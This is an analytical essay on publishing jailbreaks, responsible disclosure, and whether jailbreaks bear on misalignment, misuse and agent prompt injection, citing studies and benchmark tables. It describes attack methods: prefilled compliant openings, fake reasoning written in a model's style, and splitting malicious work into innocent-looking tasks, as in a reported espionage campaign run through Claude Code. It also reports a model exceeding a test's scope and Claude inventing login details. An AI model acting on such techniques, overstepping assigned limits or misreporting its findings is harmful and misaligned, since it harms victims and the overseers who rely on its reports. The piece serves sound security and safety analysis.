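How reckless it is to publish a jailbreak depends on the model. It hardly matters for a weak model, because its answers aren't very useful. An old prompt may not work on Fable 5, as the launch test with 30 public techniques suggested. The worst case is a very capable model with weaker protection. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. It would have been fair to call someone reckless for posting a working prompt like that on X the same day.

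Pliny argues that publishing jailbreaks exposes false confidence and gets flaws fixed, an argument with a long tradition in software security. Anthropic agrees that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm, because defenders gain more from the reports than attackers do. Responsible disclosure means telling the maker about a flaw and allowing time for a fix before publishing it, and posting a prompt within hours of a model's release leaves very little time for that.

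The comparison with ordinary software flaws is also weaker because the people an attacker might target with a jailbreak can't fix the model or switch it off. The owners of a web server can install an update or shut the server down when a researcher publishes a flaw in it. After Pliny publishes a jailbreak, only the company can fix the model, and Anthropic concedes that jailbreaks are generally harder to patch than software flaws.

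People can find jailbreaks without publishing them. The UK institute found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak through testing, and 0DIN pays researchers for theirs. Pliny adds publicity, which is useful when a company oversells its safeguards. He could get most of that publicity from screenshots and give the prompt to the company first. But screenshots alone don't settle disputes, as the argument over Fable 5 showed. A government tester could check the prompt and publish a verdict. CNAS wants the US government to set up a standing process for checking jailbreaks and authorising their disclosure.

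Telling the company first doesn't always get a jailbreak fixed either. Dave Kuszmar is the researcher whose unanswered emails iGuRu.gr reported in December, according to AInauten's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, a summary of an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He found seven ways to jailbreak language models, and two of them worked on Claude. The models gave him recipes for petrol bombs and methamphetamine, and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Kuszmar told Anthropic, which marked the two flaws "resolved". A few days before the company's stock-market debut in November, he retried one of them, called Inception, and says the same prompts still worked.

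If his account is right, Anthropic closed the report without fixing the problem, which is the strongest recent argument for going public. But the CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that publishes warnings about software flaws, had already described a jailbreak called Inception in April 2025, in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). That jailbreak draws the model into a fictional scenario. If this was the same technique, about nineteen months of publicity hadn't got it fixed either. Anthropic may have given it low priority because the outputs added little to anyone's ability to do harm. Even with advice on uranium enrichment, building an enrichment plant takes roughly the resources of a state. That would be a defensible reason for leaving the flaw alone, but not for calling it "resolved".

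One security professional complains instead that Pliny's work is overhyped and that the hype encourages rules that hurt open models. The charge of hype is fair when an alert lists a petrol bomb next to a nerve agent. The concern about rules is plausible, since a politician who hears that every model is jailbroken may decide that nobody should be able to download one. The events of June support that concern only partly. The government did overreact to a minor jailbreak, but the jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon and the controls applied to two closed models.

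Pliny seems to have drawn a lesson from that month. On 24 July 2026 he said that he had a universal jailbreak for all models and would not release it, for fear of more bans. If he meant bans on models, the fear was reasonable, because the government had just kept Fable 5 from the public for more than two weeks over something much narrower. It is still an odd reason, because someone who thought the jailbreak dangerous would withhold it to protect the people it might hurt, not to keep access to the models.

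No lab appears to have publicly answered or tested the claim by early December, and it may mean less than it seems to. A prompt that gets every model to stop refusing would be impressive, but it would extend a record Pliny already has. Anthropic's outside bug hunters failed to find one that also gets past Fable 5's classifiers across a whole class of hacking tasks. Pliny could show whether his prompt does that without publishing it, since Anthropic now accepts reports of Fable 5 hacking jailbreaks through HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit flaws privately.

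## Do jailbreaks of chatbots matter for agents and for catastrophic risk?

People draw two different conclusions from Pliny's record. The first is that if a skilled person can talk any model out of its rules, somebody will eventually misuse one to kill a great many people. The second is about misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend. On this view, a company that can't get its model to refuse reliably can't reliably give it good values either, and a very capable model with bad values would be dangerous even if nobody misused it. Yudkowsky's remark that no company could stop Pliny for 24 hours fits either conclusion, but jailbreaks are much better evidence for the one about misuse.

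### From jailbreaks to misalignment

Companies teach refusals and values in much the same way, by rewarding some answers and penalising others. If that training produces only a shallow habit of refusing, the honesty it produces might be shallow too.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with the same models before safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the first few words of an answer. A model that opened with an apology went on to refuse, but when the researchers wrote the opening of a compliant answer for Llama 2, it complied roughly half the time. They partly fixed this by training models on answers that start to comply and then refuse.

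In a May 2025 system card quoted by Willison, Anthropic reported that the same trick was still "sometimes effective" on a later model, Claude Opus 4. The trick was available to developers but not to ordinary users of the Claude app.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found a related problem in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. A model receives everything as one stream of text, with labels marking which parts come from the company, the user, a web page or the model's own earlier reasoning. It relies heavily on its own reasoning. The researchers had another AI write fake reasoning that imitated the target model's style and concluded that the request was allowed. They then put this fake reasoning in the user's message.

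The researchers tried this on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Without the fake reasoning, the models complied with at most 4% of requests, whether made plainly or with standard jailbreaks. With it, the three GPT-5 models complied with between 17% and 52%, and the other three with more than 80%. The models seemed to respond mainly to the style of the fake reasoning and hardly at all to its argument. Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones, but when the researchers reworded the reasoning so that it no longer sounded like the model, average success fell from 61% to 10%.

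Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) that a model can behave well on almost everything people normally type and still behave terribly on a few inputs that an attacker can search for. The text attacks of the time mostly failed against the best-defended chat models, but the researchers showed that those attacks also missed harmful inputs known to exist. A failed search for jailbreaks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The researchers had much more success with altered images.

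All this is decent evidence that a model that behaves well on average can still behave badly under attack. It doesn't show misalignment, because a jailbroken model is obeying a hostile user rather than pursuing its own aim. When Pliny extracts a drug recipe, he has found an input for which the company's training to be helpful outweighs its training to decline some requests.

A well-meaning agent can also do harm because it is easy to fool, which is a different defect from having bad values. A pharmacist who fills a forged prescription is an example. The experiment with fake reasoning looks like a similar case, since the models seem to have mistaken an outsider's text for their own conclusions. The comparison is a little generous to the models, because a good pharmacist would not accept the colour of a customer's shirt as a reason to fill a prescription.

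To infer misalignment from jailbreaks, someone would have to show that a model's values are as shallow as its refusals. Nobody has shown that in general, and the partial fix by Qi and colleagues suggests that depth depends on how a company trains the model. The bad behaviour would also have to appear without an attacker. Pliny keeps trying inputs until one works, which ordinary users don't do. Ordinary use might still produce situations unlike anything in training, for example when a model works alone for days with real access to computers. Finally, the model would have to pursue an aim of its own with some persistence, which giving one forbidden answer and then returning to normal doesn't show.

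Researchers can test for misalignment directly, which is more informative than any jailbreak. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cybersecurity safeguards used on Fable 5 were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

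The institute set the model an ordinary hacking exercise, and the model went beyond the assignment about one time in five. That is an alignment failure, though overreaching on an assigned task falls short of pursuing a secret project. Pliny's record of jailbreaks would not have helped anyone predict it, because a model could refuse every harmful request and still overstep in this way.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, accordingly treats misalignment as a separate threat. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as low, but lists as a limitation that there may be "context-dependent" forms, where a model behaves badly only in certain situations, that are harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Mowshowitz, who often disagrees with the company's risk judgments, tentatively agreed in November that misalignment risk was still low for Mythos 5.2.

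Jailbreaks are somewhat relevant to context-dependent misalignment. They prove that training can leave bad behaviour in place where ordinary tests don't find it, so a high average score on an alignment test should reassure us less. But they provide very little evidence about whether the hidden behaviour includes the model pursuing its own aims.

### From jailbreaks to catastrophic misuse

The argument about misuse has no such gap, because a jailbreak is itself a way to misuse a model. But it assumes that little else would stop someone who has a jailbreak.

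Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against that assumption in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). Their example is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a malicious link. The text may look just like honest marketing, and a model asked to write it lacks the context to distinguish the two. Mail filters and browsers have more of that context, so they are better placed to stop the attack. On this view, whether a model is safe depends on who uses it, for what purpose, and what other defences they face.

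*Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* (2024), by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, makes a more specific proposal. A company can offer dangerous abilities only to users whose identity it has checked, monitor use, and ban suspicious accounts. Bans matter because most jailbreaking involves failed attempts. Pliny can fail a hundred times and post the success, but a terrorist is in a much worse position if he loses his account after the third attempt and has to prove his identity to open another.

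By 2026 Anthropic had built something close to this. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. But Fable, the public version, is the same model, so it still has the dangerous abilities, behind a filter. Restricted access would reduce reliance on the filter much more if the public model lacked those abilities, though honest users would presumably lose something too.

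Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. According to Anthropic's system card, the testers got no complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one by asking it for pieces that each looked harmless or defensive and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Requests that stated the goal were blocked.

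Anthropic expected weaker models to do about as well without help, which would make the result unimportant for those flaws. The result is still a problem for a scheme based on accounts, because the second model may run on the attacker's own computer, where there is no account to ban.

In *Jailbreaking*, an undated article for the security company Blue41, Tim Van hamme agrees with Pliny that open-weight models are an easier route for serious attackers. He thinks jailbreaks do little damage for now, but expects this to change as models gain autonomy over things like payments and software engineering.

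So the replies from 2024 are stronger for some kinds of misuse than others. A criminal who sends thousands of requests gives the company many chances to notice, and a ban halfway through still prevents harm. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon might need fewer answers, and would still have them after the account was closed. In that case, preventing harm depends heavily on the filter and on how difficult the laboratory work is.

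### When the model can act

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a browser or a command line, over many steps. A jailbroken chatbot gives its user text that the user must then act on, while a jailbroken agent can take those actions itself.

The clearest case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state ran attacks through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

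This was a jailbreak, because the attackers were the users. They told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company doing defensive tests, and they split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. Once Claude accepted the story, it could keep going through thousands of requests. In a chat, a person would have had to type each question and carry out each answer.

Refusal training failed here and there were real victims, which Pliny's screenshots have never shown. Monitoring did catch the group, and Anthropic banned the accounts and notified those affected. This partly supports Greenblatt and Shlegeris, though the bans came too late for the organisations already breached. How much Claude added is less clear. The group relied heavily on standard hacking tools, a state can hire hackers, and Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as a secret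 discovery. Outsiders also had few technical details to check Anthropic's account against. Claude probably helped most by saving labour, which let a few people attack many targets at once.

Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a problem that ordinary chatbots mostly don't have. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and those instructions make the agent act against its user's wishes. The user may be honest and unaware of the attack.

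*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by Andy Zou and colleagues, reports a public competition that covered both kinds of attack. For about a month in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for cash prizes by attacking 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 got an agent to break its rules. In one example, a user persuaded a medical assistant to look up and reveal another patient's records. The paper calls that a prompt injection, but it is a jailbreak as this report uses the word, because the user was the attacker.

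About one attempt in thirty succeeded, but an attacker can try many times. For most of the forbidden behaviours, nearly all the agents complied within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks hidden in material the agent read worked several times as often as attacks typed by the user. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

Ye and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both kinds of attack. In their prompt injection experiment, an agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden instruction to upload the file. A fake user command worked at most 2% of the time on every model except one small open-weight model, where it worked 26% of the time. Adding fake reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on every model.

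They then measured, from the internal activity of open-weight models, how strongly a model treated a hidden command as the user's words. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate was 2% for the commands that registered least as the user's words and 70% for those that registered most. So the same flaw, in which a model identifies the speaker by how the text sounds, can lead to both chat jailbreaks and hijacked agents. This is the best technical reason to think that chatbot jailbreaks are informative about agents. But the researchers took their internal measurements on only four models, all far smaller than today's best.

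Newer models do much better on prompt injection tests. In May 2025 the safeguards on Opus 4 stopped 89% of attacks, and Willison objected that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade". His standard is severe but fair, because an attacker who finds the one attack in a hundred that works can use it again on other people. The table gives later prompt injection results from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and from a later Decoder report for the other three models.

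| Model | Test | Tries | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Same | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Same | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
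| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Same | 15 | 2.8% |
| Opus 5 | Same | 15 | 2.0% |

Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. Against Opus 4.5, a single attempt worked 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts worked 63% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of working, the second figure would be about 99%, so some of the scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

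The Decoder later reported that attackers' success over 15 tries fell from 5.5% against Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5, and that no attack on a browser agent running Opus 5 worked in 129 test scenarios. These are large gains on a problem that OpenAI said in December 2025 might never be fully solved. But it is hard to tell from a benchmark whether a model recognises where text came from or has learned to spot familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues think current defences mostly spot familiar attacks, and they cite earlier work in which human attackers succeeded close to 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A competition like the one in 2025, where people can adapt their attacks, would test Opus 5 better than another fixed set of scenarios.

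Of these results, those for Opus 4.6 best support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The model withstood 200 attempts in one setting but usually failed in another. A company can therefore make an agent much safer without a better model, for instance by keeping an agent that reads strangers' emails away from confidential files, or by requiring a person to approve each payment.

The account checks that Greenblatt and Shlegeris recommend don't help much here, because the account belongs to the victim. The attacker may have no account, or may use a respectable one to practice the attack on a harmless file of their own.

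For most agents today, the likely result of a prompt injection is stolen data or money, which is serious but well short of a catastrophe. The danger grows with what the agent can do and is allowed to do. An organisation that passes Anthropic's checks can give a Mythos agent hacking abilities that Anthropic withholds from the public, but those checks don't cover the web pages the agent reads. On the Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 tries succeeded against Mythos 5 in 2.6% of cases. The test doesn't measure how much damage a hijacked Mythos agent could do before somebody noticed.
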